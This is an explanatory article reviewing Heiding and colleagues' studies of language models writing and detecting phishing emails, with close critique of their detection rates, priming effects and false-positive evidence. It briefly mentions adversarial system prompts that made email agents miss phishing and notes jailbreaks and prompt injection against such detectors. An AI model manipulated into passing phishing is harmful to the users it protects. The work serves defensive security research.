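# Fred Heiding's tests of language models as phishing detectors

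## What did Heiding's team set out to test?

Phishing is online fraud that uses a message disguised as legitimate to make the recipient click a link, reveal data or pay. NIST's *phishing*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, collects several official definitions, and in most of them the attacker impersonates a business or person the recipient would trust. In spear phishing, the attacker uses information about one person or a small group to tailor the message to them. NCSC's *Phishing attacks*, guidance from the British government's cyber security centre, makes the same distinction. A mass campaign sends emails indiscriminately to millions of inboxes, while a targeted attacker first learns something about the company or its employees.

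Tailoring a phishing email to its recipient used to take time. Large language models, neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, can write fluent prose on request and save most of that time. Fred Heiding, a security researcher at Harvard, has measured how this affects attackers and defenders. He and several co-authors had language models write phishing emails, sent them to volunteers and counted who clicked. The team then gave emails of the same kinds to language models and asked what the emails were for and how suspicious they looked.

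### Two studies in several versions

The work consists of two studies, each of which exists in more than one version. Heiding carried out the first in 2023 with Bruce Schneier, Arun Vishwanath, Jeremy Bernstein and Peter S. Park. He presented it that August at Black Hat USA, a large security conference. BizTech's *Black Hat USA 2023* (2023) covered the talk under a headline about detecting phishing, although much of the study was about writing phishing emails. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) released the full account the same month as a preprint, *Devising and Detecting Phishing*. A white paper for the conference has the same title and results but leaves out Park's name. IEEE Access published the study on 11 March 2024 as *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024).

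For the second study, Simon Lermen and Andrew Kao joined Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath. Their preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), came out in December 2024. *Expert Systems With Applications* published the final version online on 6 February 2026, with Claudio Mayrink Verdun as a sixth author and a shorter title, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. Despite the 2026 date, the detection results concern models from 2024, and the main figures are the same in both versions.

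### What ordinary filters look at

An ordinary mail filter relies mostly on things other than the meaning of the text. The simplest check, signature detection, blocks messages that contain a passage of text, a link or an attachment people have already reported as malicious. Filters also check whether the sending server has sent spam before, whether the links lead to sites on a blocklist, and whether the message really comes from the domain it names. To check the domain, receiving servers use three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to compare the message with records that the domain's owner has published. Filters also use trained classifiers, programs that learn from large collections of labelled emails which features tend to go with phishing.

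Large providers run all of these together. Microsoft says its Office 365 mail service blocks senders with a bad reputation, checks authentication, uses lists of bad links, runs several antivirus engines, opens links and attachments in isolation, and applies machine-learning models. Microsoft tells administrators that the final verdict combines the message's content with the sender's reputation, the sending pattern, the authentication results and other signals.

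Signature detection works because a mass phishing campaign sends the same words to many people, so filters can use the first few reports to protect everyone else. An attacker with a language model can word each email differently, which leaves no repeated text to match. In the conclusion of their December 2024 preprint, Heiding and colleagues call signature detection obsolete against attackers who use language models.

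The researchers had run into the effect themselves. When they tried using old spam as the ordinary phishing email for their experiment, many mail clients blocked it, often because it contained text or links that people had already reported. Heiding and colleagues add in the 2026 version that no filter blocked any of the AI-written emails. This observation came from preparing an experiment on people and is weak evidence about filters. The team dropped the blocked emails and didn't report how many there were. It also sent its messages from domains bought for the study, which gave reputation checks little information to use.

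"Obsolete" also goes too far if the claim is about filtering as a whole. An email with unique wording still has a sender and usually a link, which reputation lists and authentication checks can examine. (Authentication can confirm which domain sent a message, but a fraudster can own a domain.) Fluent, individual writing prevents filters from matching an email to known content, and it probably reduces some of the classifiers' advantage too. Trained classifiers often reach an accuracy well above 95%, as Heiding and colleagues point out in the IEEE Access version. But researchers usually measure this on public collections of old phishing emails, many of which are crude, as Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov note in *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025). A classifier trained on clumsy emails may be less accurate on well-written ones.

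### Reading for intent

Heiding's team wanted to know whether a language model could work out what an email's sender is trying to get the recipient to do, and whether the stated reason explains it. For example, one of the 2023 test emails posed as a Starbucks promotion and asked students to sign in with their university account to claim a gift card. The spelling is fine and the wording might not appear on any list of known phishing, but a careful reader can still ask why a coffee chain would want a university login. In 2023 the team found other researchers using language models to detect phishing websites and links, but found no one who had used them to detect the intention of a phishing email.

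Eilertsen and colleagues have since taken up the idea, crediting Heiding's team with stressing intent as a way to tell marketing from phishing. They point out that many filters concentrate on metadata the user never sees, while an experienced person would recognise some of the emails that slip through just by reading them. They hypothesise that a language model can recognise these emails in the same way, alongside the existing checks.

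Heiding and colleagues describe two ways to use a language model to detect phishing. One is to ask whether an email is malicious and how sure the model is, which makes the model a classifier like any other. The other, which they find more interesting, is to ask why the email might be malicious and what the recipient should do about it. Some of the models in the 2023 test advised ignoring the link and looking for the gift-card offer on the company's own website, which is advice a blocklist cannot give.

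Heiding and colleagues write in the 2023 preprint that a well-made phishing email differs from a marketing email only in what the sender intends. The later papers repeat the point about legitimate emails in general. The papers use this similarity to explain why AI companies struggle to stop their models from writing phishing emails. A model that refused to write convincing promotional emails would be useless for a lot of honest work. The similarity is also a problem for a detector, which has to infer the sender's intention from the email alone.

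The human-written phishing email from the 2024 study shows how hard it can be to judge intent from the text alone. It invites students of all backgrounds to apply as research assistants, mentions a list of projects and gives a deadline. Real laboratories send emails like this every term. Nothing in the body shows that it is phishing, so a reader has to check the sender's address or ask the university. In the larger 2024 test, the team gave the models the sender's address along with the subject and body, so that test did not measure only how well they judged intent from prose.

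### The human results

The attack half of the two studies supplied many of the test emails and a human score to compare with the models'. In 2023 the team randomly divided 112 volunteers from a university into four groups and sent each group a gift-card offer in the name of Starbucks. The control group received an existing phishing email, and the others received an email written by GPT-4, an email written by people using the V-Triad, or an email that combined the two methods. GPT-4 was a leading OpenAI model at the time, and the V-Triad is Vishwanath's framework for what makes a deceptive email convincing. In 2024 the team sent each of 101 new volunteers a reworked spam email, the human experts' invitation, an email that an AI tool had researched and written for that person, or an AI email that a human had been allowed to correct. The links were harmless and led to information about the study.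 The click-through rate is the share of recipients who clicked the link.

| Study | Control | AI alone | Human expert | AI with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 112 participants | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% (V-Triad) | 43–81% (GPT-4 and V-Triad) |
| 2024, 101 participants | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |

AI alone went from far behind the human experts to level with them in about a year. But the two rows are not fully comparable, because in 2023 the AI email was much the same for everyone, while in 2024 the tool wrote a separate one for each person. The groups were also small. The 2024 expert figure is 13 clicks out of 24 emails, so a gap of two percentage points between groups is too small to be meaningful.

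The ranges in the 2023 row show the results of two ways of counting, not margins of error. Only 77 of the 112 participants answered the emails that the team sent after the experiment to hand out the promised reward, and the team suspected that many of the others rarely checked their mail. People who never open an email can't fall for it, so Heiding and colleagues calculated each rate twice, once for all participants and once for only those who had clicked or answered the follow-up survey. The second figure is always higher because it leaves out only people who had not clicked. For the combined emails, the rate rises from 43% to 81%.

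The 2024 study has the same problem, but its table has single figures because Heiding and colleagues counted all 101 participants. They report that only 60 showed any activity and that the true rates could therefore be higher.

This matters for detection because the team uses the same people as its human benchmark, counting anyone who did not click the link as having detected the phishing attempt. That is generous to humans. The published 2024 rates work out at about 44 clicks and 57 people who did not click, 41 of whom showed no activity at all. Some of them may have read the email and recognized it as phishing, but others probably never saw it or had no interest in a research project. The benchmark is also biased in the other direction, since the volunteers had signed up for what the team described as targeted marketing emails and so had some reason to expect unfamiliar offers. The human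 score that the team compares with the models' results is therefore rather noisy.

### Two rates

Two numbers describe how well a model detects phishing emails. The detection rate is the share of phishing emails it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate emails it flags.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 emails in a day, of which 20 are phishing and 980 are legitimate. A detector flags 18 of the phishing emails, a detection rate of 90%, and 49 of the legitimate ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. So 49 of the 67 warnings the staff see are about legitimate emails, even though both rates sound respectable. Most people would stop reading the warnings after a week of this.

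Neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate is useful alone, because a detector that flags every email has a detection rate of 100% and one that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of zero. Heiding and colleagues say in the 2026 paper that nobody can use a system with a high false-positive rate, however much phishing it catches.

The two rates also make the marketing-email problem more precise. If phishing and honest emails had identical wording, a detector given only the wording would have to treat them alike, so one that flagged 90% of the phishing would also flag 90% of the honest mail. When a detector flags most of the phishing and little of the honest mail, the emails in the test must therefore have differed in something available to it, such as the request, the style or the sender's address. The honest emails may also have been about other things. It is fairly easy to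 tell a fake invitation to join a research project from a shop's newsletter, but hard to tell it from a real invitation. A low false-positive rate is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the legitimate emails in the test included some that closely resembled the phishing.

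## Does it matter how the model is asked?

Heiding and colleagues asked language models about the same emails in two ways, because people read an email more carefully when asked whether it is suspicious than when clearing their inbox. For the intent question, they asked what an email was for, without mentioning suspicion. For the suspicion question, they asked how suspicious the email was, which they call priming the model for suspicion. They tried both questions in two small tests of 20 emails each and report that models caught much more phishing with the suspicion question.

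### Two tests of 20 emails

In 2023 the team tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1, and the chatbots Bard (Google's, which ran on the PaLM model) and ChatLLaMA (which used Meta's Llama 2). Each model read four emails of each type from the click experiment (control, GPT-4, V-Triad and combined) and four legitimate marketing emails from the researchers' own inboxes. For every email the team asked the intent question, the suspicion question (with the answer as a percentage), how the recipient should reply, and how likely it was that an AI had written the text. The models got plain text, with no logos or graphics, and the team reset them before each email.

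The control emails were varied and included a Starbucks gift offer, a threat of a copyright lawsuit, a demand to validate an email account within 72 hours, and an offer of $500 a week for part-time work. The other 12 phishing emails used only four stories, each in three wordings: a Starbucks gift card, a free month of Disney+ for Walmart customers, half-price fruit at Whole Foods, and a notice about a university shuttle bus.

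In the third quarter of 2024 the team ran a similar test with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Gemini and Llama 3.1 405B. The team gave each model five spam emails from the researchers' inboxes, five emails by human experts, five by the team's AI tool and five legitimate ones. It now asked for a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and dropped the question about AI authorship. All nine models in the two tests have since been replaced by newer ones, so the scores don't describe current models. The tests still show how much a score can depend on the question.

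### What the suspicion question changed

Claude 1 did best in the 2023 test, and it is the only model there whose detection rates Heiding and colleagues give as numbers. The rates are percentages of only four emails of each type, so 25% means one email. The last column of the table gives the human benchmark from the click experiment.

| Type of phishing email | Claude 1, intent question | Claude 1, suspicion question | People who did not click |
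|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 72–81% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 56–70% |
| V-Triad | no figure given | 4 of 4 (100%) | 21–31% |
| GPT-4 and V-Triad | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 19–57% |

Over the three types with both figures, Claude went from 5 detections out of 12 to 11 out of 12, a big jump that is unlikely to be pure luck. The exact rates are less certain. A model that catches 60% of one type of email in the long run would still catch all four in a sample about one time in eight, and the emails were not independent of each other because some stories were repeated. Heiding and colleagues say in the preprint that the numbers are only an indication and that firmer conclusions need a larger sample. The Black Hat white paper gives the same numbers without this warning.

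It's less clear why the intent question did so badly. Suppose a model answers that the purpose of the Starbucks email is to offer students a gift card and get them to sign in. That describes the text accurately, but it counts as a miss because the model didn't say the offer might be fake. The model may not have detected anything suspicious, or it may have detected something and not mentioned it because the question didn't ask. Either way, someone who asks an AI assistant to summarise their inbox gets a summary of a phishing email and no warning.

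The suspicion question also differs from the intent question in that it asks for a number instead of a description, so the model has to commit to a judgment. To find out which difference mattered, the team could have asked how likely the email was to be legitimate, which also calls for a number but doesn't suggest that anything is wrong. It did not try this. The 2023 papers also don't explain what percentage counted as a detection, or how the researchers decided whether a written answer to the intent question had identified the phishing.

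The order of the questions may also have mattered. The team reset the models between emails, but the papers mention no reset between questions, so a model may still have had its answer about intent in its context when it was asked about suspicion. In the larger 2024 test, the team sent each question separately so that one judgement could not influence another.

Later work suggests that wording still matters a great deal for newer models. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) measures how the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any email arrives, affects phishing detection by several leading models acting as email agents. Failure rates exceeded 97% under the worst instructions, which the researchers had optimised to make the agents fail. This is a worst case, since a company would not write such instructions on purpose, but it means that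 a detection rate describes a model together with its instructions, and Heiding's team compared only two short questions.

### False alarms

A question can make a model flag more phishing either by helping it tell phishing from legitimate emails or by making it more willing to call any email suspicious. In the second case, false alarms rise along with detections, so the tests include legitimate emails to tell the two cases apart.

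When asked the suspicion question in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all 20 emails correctly, flagging the 15 phishing emails and clearing the five legitimate ones. In the introduction to the 2026 paper, Heiding and colleagues conclude that priming did not increase false-positive rates for models in general, and they recommend it as a strategy. They repeat the claim about false positives in the discussion. But in the results section, they report that some models, "like Mistral, suffered from extensive false positives when primed for suspicion."

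These statements can't both hold for all five models. The general claim seems to describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer, and even for that model the evidence is only five legitimate emails. A model that wrongly flags one legitimate email in five would still clear all five about a third of the time. The larger test doesn't support the claim either, because the team did not ask the intent question there and so had no unprimed false-positive rate for comparison. The small test supports a narrower conclusion, that priming helped but caused many false alarms in at least one model, though not in Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a handful of emails. Anyone who wants to use the suspicion question with another model would have to check that model's false alarms first.

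### Answers that changed between runs

In 2023, Bard and ChatLLaMA could give quite different results when the team asked the same question about the same email several times, even after a reset. Without a reset, repeatedly asking Bard whether there could be anything suspicious about an email often raised its estimate by 10 to 20 percentage points each time, until it reached 100%, even for harmless emails.

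Some variation is normal, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Bard's steady climb is more worrying. A likely explanation is that the earlier questions stayed in the conversation and hinted that the user expected a different answer. If so, this is an extreme form of the priming effect, and it plainly had nothing to do with the email. A nervous user who asks three times would get a more alarming answer than someone who asks once.

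Claude's results rarely changed, and GPT-4's were fairly stable. In the IEEE Access version, Heiding and colleagues wrote that models must become more consistent before anyone can rely on them to detect phishing, and that they expected this to happen soon. The papers don't report how many runs each score is based on. This matters for the unstable models, because a single run could have scored well above or below their usual performance.

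Asking the models whether AI had written an email gave less informative results. GPT-4 kept replying that it was too hard to tell. The other three models recognised all the control emails as human work, and one reason quoted in the white paper was that the tone fitted "the scammy sales pitch of a human." However, a model that called every email human-written would also have got the control emails right. Knowing whether AI wrote an email is also of limited use to a defender, because honest companies use AI to write their emails too.

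### A notice about a shuttle bus

One story from the 2023 test shows how hard it is to interpret a perfect score. In the V-Triad version, the email tells a university community that a station will close for two weeks in July for maintenance and upgrades, so the university's shuttle buses will run an extended service for students who stay on campus over the summer. It refers readers to the shuttle service's website for the timetable. It doesn't ask for a password or payment, threaten the reader, or offer a reward.

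The GPT-4 version and the combined version are a little longer but make the same announcement. When the team asked the suspicion question, Claude flagged every email of all three types, so it must have flagged all three notices. Heiding and colleagues count these as successes, which is correct under the rules of the test because the team had written the notices as phishing.

But the model had only the text, with no sender's address to check. Claude is a stable model, so it would almost certainly have flagged a genuine notice with the same words. The test could not record such a false alarm because it included no genuine notice. The four legitimate emails were a privacy-policy update from the exercise app Strava, a financial newsletter, an advertisement for a cocktail and a welcome message from the Starbucks rewards programme. None came from a university or concerned transport.

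Claude may have picked up on something subtle, such as the vague wording or the missing contact details. Or, once asked about suspicion, it may have given a high score to any unsolicited notice that sends people to a website. To tell which, the team would have needed to test whether Claude cleared real university notices, ideally about bus services and building works.

This problem affects some emails more than others. The Starbucks email asks for a university login, which is odd, and a model that flags the email may have noticed this. The shuttle notice is the hard case, and it accounts for a quarter of the emails behind each of Claude's three perfect scores.

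### The comparison with people

Heiding and colleagues conclude from the 2023 test that the models sometimes detected phishing better than people but were often slightly less accurate. Whether Claude 1 beat the participants depends almost entirely on the question. On the suspicion question, it did far better than they did on the three types of well-written email and matched them on the control emails. On the intent question, it did much worse than they did on GPT-4's emails and scored within the human range on the control and combined emails.

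The intent question allows a fairer comparison with people, because nobody had told the participants to look for phishing as they went through their email. The team's own charts put the human rate next to the results for the intent question. Claims that the models beat people are harder to defend when they rest on the suspicion question, which gave the models a hint the participants never had. This also applies to the 2024 study, where Heiding and colleagues point out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught emails that had fooled human recipients. It did so after being prompted to be suspicious, unlike the recipients.

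Even on the intent question, the human and model rates are only loosely comparable. The human rate for 2023 counts people who never opened the email, and it comes from the Starbucks emails alone, while each of Claude's scores covers four different emails. People could also see the logo, the sender's name and address, and a footer saying that the email belonged to a research study, none of which the models had. Eight participants later said that the sender's address looked odd, although some may have noticed it only when the team asked for their reasons.

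A proper comparison would ask people the suspicion question too. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a similar test, a survey whose participants knew they were judging how suspicious emails were. They rated spear phishing written by language models as significantly less suspicious than real spear-phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects reports of attacks. So people can find AI-written phishing more believable than ordinary phishing even when they are on the alert. Claude 1 showed the opposite pattern in 2023, missing one of the control emails and none of GPT-4's, but a difference of one email is too small to draw conclusions from. The survey participants and Heiding's models judged different emails, so the two studies can't show whether people or models are better at detecting phishing.

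### Advice on replying

The team also asked each model how the recipient should answer the email. In 2023, most of the useful advice came from Claude. Besides sending the recipient to the company's own website, it often suggested contacting the company to confirm the offer, or advised against replying. GPT-4 rarely gave useful advice, and Bard and ChatLLaMA never did. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues called the models' recommendations excellent, citing advice to check a request through a second communication channel.

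This may be the most practical result of the two tests, because a model can give good advice even when its verdict is wrong. A reader who ignores the link in the shuttle notice and looks up the timetable on the university's own website is safe if the notice is phishing, and loses perhaps a minute if it is genuine. If a false alarm blocked the notice, the same reader could be left waiting at a closed station.

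Still, the researchers judged the advice only by impression. They did not score the answers in either study or compare them with the standard guidance that many organisations already give their staff. They asked about replying after asking about suspicion, so the models may have been more cautious than they would be for a user who only asks for help with a reply. Advice to check an offer elsewhere also protects only the people who follow it, and the team did not show the advice to any recipients to see whether they would.

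## How much phishing did the models catch in the larger test, and what did they miss?

Twenty emails are too few to measure a detection rate, so the team automated the procedure and ran it on 381 emails with the two models that had looked most promising, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Claude caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o caught about a quarter of the phishing emails and flagged two legitimate ones.

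### How the test worked

The model received each email's sender address, subject line and body, and estimated how likely the email was to be suspicious. The team used function calling, which makes a model return its answer in a fixed format, to force a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. An email that scored 50 or more counted as flagged. Heiding and colleagues explain in the 2026 version that they left examples of phishing out of the prompt because they wanted to see whether an off-the-shelf model could work as a filter. The test did not include the intent question.

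The phishing emails fell into eight categories. The team's AI tool had written 51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the volunteers in the click experiment, 26 of those with some human help. For the test, it used five models to write another 250, one from each model to each of 50 invented people with detailed profiles like those of the real volunteers. The rest were 53 conventional phishing emails, mostly from public collections, and nine that human experts had written by hand.

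| Type of email | Number | GPT-4o: mean score | GPT-4o: flagged | Claude: mean score | Claude: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 22 | 11% | 15 | 0% |
| AI tool, real volunteers | 51 | 32 | 15% | 83 | 100% |
| AI tool using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 24 | 2% | 79 | 100% |
| AI tool using o1-preview | 50 | 28 | 4% | 81 | 100% |
| AI tool using GPT-4o | 50 | 34 | 14% | 83 | 100% |
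| AI tool using GPT-3.5 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 84 | 100% |
| AI tool using Llama 3.1 | 50 | 38 | 22% | 84 | 100% |
| Conventional phishing | 53 | 63 | 69% | 76 | 81% |
| Human experts | 9 | 52 | 55% | 81 | 100% |

Claude caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails, which matches the 97.25% that Heiding and colleagues report. All ten it missed were conventional phishing emails. The researchers give no total for GPT-4o, but its percentages work out to about 96 emails caught, or 26%.

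The abstract of the 2026 paper calls the 97.25% "detection accuracy", which is a little misleading because the figure is a detection rate, the share of phishing emails that were caught. Accuracy normally means the share of all emails, phishing and legitimate, that a detector classifies correctly. Because 363 of the 381 emails were phishing, a program that flagged everything would have had an accuracy of 95%.

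### Could a lower threshold have rescued GPT-4o?

A model can do badly at a threshold of 50 just because it gives every email a low score. If GPT-4o had scored phishing emails at about 40 and legitimate ones at about 10, a threshold of 25 would have separated them.

The mean scores suggest that a lower threshold wouldn't have helped. GPT-4o gave the phishing emails written by Claude an average score of 24 and the legitimate emails an average of 22. A threshold low enough to catch most of Claude's emails would have to be around 20, and many legitimate emails probably scored about that much too. The averages don't show how widely individual scores varied, so a lower threshold might have done somewhat better than they suggest. At the threshold of 50, GPT-4o flagged a larger share of the legitimate emails than of Claude's phishing emails.

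A lower threshold would have helped more with the emails from GPT-3.5, whose scores averaged 50. GPT-4o generally gave higher scores to conventional phishing and to the oldest model's emails, which fits the idea that it relied on clumsy writing as a sign of phishing. It caught only 14% of the emails it had written itself, so being the author gave it no obvious advantage.

Claude's averages were much further apart, at 15 for legitimate emails and 79 to 84 for everything the AI tool or the experts had written. Poor writing can't explain those high scores, because Claude also rated most of the AI-written emails highly for quality and relevance when the team asked about those separately.

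### The ten emails that Claude missed

One model caught every email written by human experts but missed a fifth of the everyday phishing, which Heiding and colleagues had expected to be rather easy to detect. They don't offer an explanation, but say this shows how uncertain the nature of language models still is.

Claude may have caught all nine expert emails partly by chance, since a model that catches 81% of such emails in the long run would still catch all nine about 15% of the time. So the test isn't strong evidence that Claude is better at catching expert phishing than ordinary phishing. The contrast with the 301 emails from the AI tool is far too large to be due to chance, but those emails had a lot in common.

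The ten conventional phishing emails that Claude missed may also have looked unusually harmless. Each scored below 50, so the 43 it caught must have averaged at least about 82 to bring the category's mean up to 76. That is as high as Claude's scores for AI-written phishing, so it evidently had no general difficulty with conventional phishing.

Some of the missed emails may have been ordinary spam. The conventional emails came from a 2007 NIST collection, examples published by Berkeley's security group, and one researcher's inbox. The NIST collection contains spam as well as phishing, and a model could reasonably give a low suspicion score to an unwanted advertisement for a real product.

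Newer models treat phishing and spam very differently. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) asked two models to sort emails into phishing, spam and valid mail. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading only the subject and body, classed just 33 phishing emails as valid, but it recognised only 29% of the spam and classed most of the rest as valid. Labels in old collections can also be wrong. One email labelled as phishing turned out to be a genuine enquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. When given the sender and link information, Gemini classed every version of it as valid. Heiding's team could check both explanations by reading the ten missed emails, but the team's papers don't describe those emails or say which collection they came from.

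### Had the models seen the old emails before?

Another concern is that Claude's results on conventional phishing may overstate how well it detects new phishing emails. The 2007 emails had been public for many years before these models were trained, so they may have been in the training data, and a model could have recognised them from memory. Heiding and colleagues raised this problem in the December 2024 preprint.

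In the 2026 version, Heiding and his coauthors add an argument against memory being the main reason for Claude's success. If it had been, Claude should have done best on the old emails, but it scored 81% on those and 100% on AI-written emails that it could never have seen.

This argument holds for the overall result, because most of Claude's detections were among 301 emails that the team had only just generated, which it can't have memorised. But memorisation could still have raised the 81%. The old emails may have been harder for Claude for some other reason, and its rate on similar but unfamiliar emails could be lower still. A better check would have been to compare the 2007 emails with those from the researcher's own inbox, which are much less likely to have been in the training data. Heiding and colleagues recommend that future tests use only phishing emails from after 2025.

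### One tool and one prompt template

The 301 AI-written emails make up 83% of the phishing in the test. All of them came from the team's own tool, which used the same prompt template each time to specify things like the writing style, the elements to include and how to place the link. They look varied because five models wrote them for many different recipients.

If the template left a pattern in the emails, such as a flattering reference to the recipient's work followed by an invitation and a deadline, a model that flagged it would catch nearly all 301. Another attacker's emails might not share that pattern. Claude's perfect score is therefore strong evidence that it can detect emails from this tool, but much weaker evidence that it can detect AI-written phishing in general.

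Of the 62 phishing emails that didn't come from the tool, Claude caught 52, or 84%, and GPT-4o caught about 42, or 68%. Claude still did better, but the gap is much smaller than 97% against 26%.

Heiding and colleagues report an average of 97.64% when each category is weighted equally, almost the same as the original figure. This can't settle the question of the template, though, because six of the eight phishing categories came from the same tool.

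The team also designed these emails to persuade people and didn't try to deceive the detector. *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, an online summary of the research, gives the 97.25% figure and warns that jailbreaks and prompt injections (inputs that manipulate a model) pose a significant challenge for this kind of defence.

### The sender's address

When the team asked Claude to explain its suspicion, it often cited the sender's address and what the email said about the sender. Volunteers in the click experiment had also named the sender as a reason for suspicion more often than anything else. Heiding and colleagues were not surprised by this, because they had to send the emails from a custom domain. An email that claims to come from a university researcher looks odd if the address doesn't belong to the university.

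Checking the sender's address is sensible, and a working filter would also have access to it. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which Llama 3.1 detected that a message in Facebook's name came from an unrelated address. But checking the address doesn't help when an attacker has taken over a real account. If the attacker sends a fake invitation from a professor's own account, the name, address and university all match, and only the request itself can raise suspicion.

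*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written phishing from inside the organisation worked as well as phishing by communications professionals. Heiding's test had no category for emails from hijacked accounts.

It's hard to tell how much Claude depended on the address. A model's explanation is not always a reliable guide to what produced its score, and the team didn't repeat the test with the addresses removed. Toth and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but they added links and attachment names along with the sender. With the extra information, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 13 phishing emails as valid instead of 33, and flagged 215 valid emails as phishing instead of 398. So Gemini could catch nearly all the phishing from the text alone, and the added details mostly reduced false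 alarms. The details may have helped more than they would in real life, because Toth and colleagues allowed only look-alike or invented domains in the phishing emails they generated.

### What 18 legitimate emails can show

Claude's false-positive rate was zero, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A model that wrongly flags 5% of legitimate emails would clear all 18 about 40% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 15% would still do so about 5% of the time.

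If Claude's true false-positive rate is *p*, its probability of clearing 18 independent legitimate emails is (1 − *p*)¹⁸. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 15%, so 15% is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). Claude's real rate could well have been far lower, but 18 emails are too few to establish that. They are also too few for GPT-4o's two false alarms to show that it was worse than Claude in this respect.

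To show with the same confidence that the false alarm rate was below 1%, a team would need to test about 300 legitimate emails with no false alarms, or about 3,000 to show that it was below 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that the 18 emails were typical of the mail a filter would see. They came from the researchers' own inboxes, and the papers don't describe them further, so readers can't tell whether any resembled the phishing. For tests involving fraudulent video and voice calls, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends legitimate examples matched to the fraudulent ones, since a genuine caller can also be in a hurry.

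In the 2026 version, Heiding and colleagues defend the unbalanced dataset by saying that they wanted to measure detection across many kinds of phishing and included legitimate emails mainly to check for false positives. They accept that the imbalance limits what they can claim about general email filtering, and recommend balanced datasets for future work.

The defence is fair for the detection rate, which adding legitimate emails would not have changed. The problem with the false-positive rate is that 18 legitimate emails are too few, however many phishing emails they are tested alongside. Using 3,000 would have been plenty, even with the same 363 phishing emails. It is strange that Heiding and colleagues measured a rate they consider so important on their second-smallest category.

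### False alarms in an ordinary inbox

The difference between a false-positive rate of 0.1% and one of 15% matters so much because most email is legitimate. In their cost calculations, Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of all emails are phishing. On that base rate, 10,000 incoming emails would include 100 phishing emails and 9,900 legitimate ones. A detector with Claude's detection rate would catch about 97 of the 100. The number of false alarms depends on a rate that the test could not pin down:

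| False-positive rate | Legitimate emails flagged | Share of flagged emails that are phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 99 | 50% |
| 15% | 1,485 | 6% |

All three false-alarm rates are consistent with seeing no false alarms in 18 emails. At the lowest rate, an employee could take nearly every warning seriously, but at the highest, about 15 out of 16 warnings would be wrong. An organisation that automatically blocked flagged emails would then lose much of its legitimate mail.

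The share of flagged emails that are phishing is called precision, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. *PhreshPhish* (2025) tested detectors of phishing websites at base rates from 5% down to 0.05%, and every detector's precision fell as phishing became rarer. In Heiding's test, 95% of the emails were phishing, so even GPT-4o had a precision of about 98%, with about 96 phishing emails and two legitimate ones flagged. That figure is no use for predicting how well it would do in an office.

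More recent models can still mistake legitimate emails for phishing. In *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), four systems caught between 92% and 98% of the phishing emails, but roughly three in ten of the emails they flagged were legitimate.

### Choosing the threshold

In *How effective are large language models in detecting phishing emails?*, Hua, Wang and Lutchkus (2024) criticised the team's earlier IEEE Access study for using answers in the form of a certainty level. They argued that this doesn't match real conditions, because a mail filter must decisively block or allow each email. In their own test, they told the models to call each email either phishing or legitimate.

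The threshold in the 381-email test partly answers this objection, because it turns every score into a decision. A score is also more flexible than a verdict, because an organisation could deliver emails that score below 30, add a warning to those between 30 and 70, and hold the rest for someone to check. When a model replies only "phishing" or "legitimate", the threshold is in effect built into the model, and nobody can see or adjust it.

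Heiding and colleagues chose a suspicion threshold of 50 because it is the midpoint of the scale. They take a higher score to mean that the model considers the email more likely suspicious than legitimate. They note that a threshold of 70 would reduce false alarms but miss more sophisticated attacks, while 30 would do the opposite. They don't report results for either threshold.

The midpoint is not an obvious cutoff, because the scores probably weren't true probabilities of phishing and a missed attack probably doesn't do the same amount of harm as a false alarm. The models were asked how likely the email was to be suspicious, but the scale ran from "not suspicious" to "extremely suspicious", which describes a degree of suspicion. A clumsy but genuine email might deserve a 60 on that scale. And a lost newsletter does much less harm than a stolen password, although a lost contract might not.

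An organisation could instead set the threshold by testing the model on its own mail, but it would have to repeat the test as the mail changes, because a threshold set on older mail can produce many more false alarms on newer mail. In *CyberCane* (2026), conventional text classifiers with thresholds set to flag 1% of legitimate emails in older public collections flagged 20% to 23% of those in a recent one. For a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, that would be about 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 100. Even a threshold above the score of every legitimate email in the older validation set flagged 8.9% of the newer legitimate emails.

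## Are language models ready to defend against phishing, as the authors conclude?

Heiding's team has given three different answers. In IEEE Access in March 2024, they wrote that "more progress is required" before anyone can rely on language models to detect phishing, because models disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their answers. In the December 2024 preprint, they reported a 97.25% detection rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but warned that language models raise attackers' incentives "far more than they benefit defenders." By 2026, they were advising organisations to deploy AI defences before attacks intensify, because "the technology is ready and effective."

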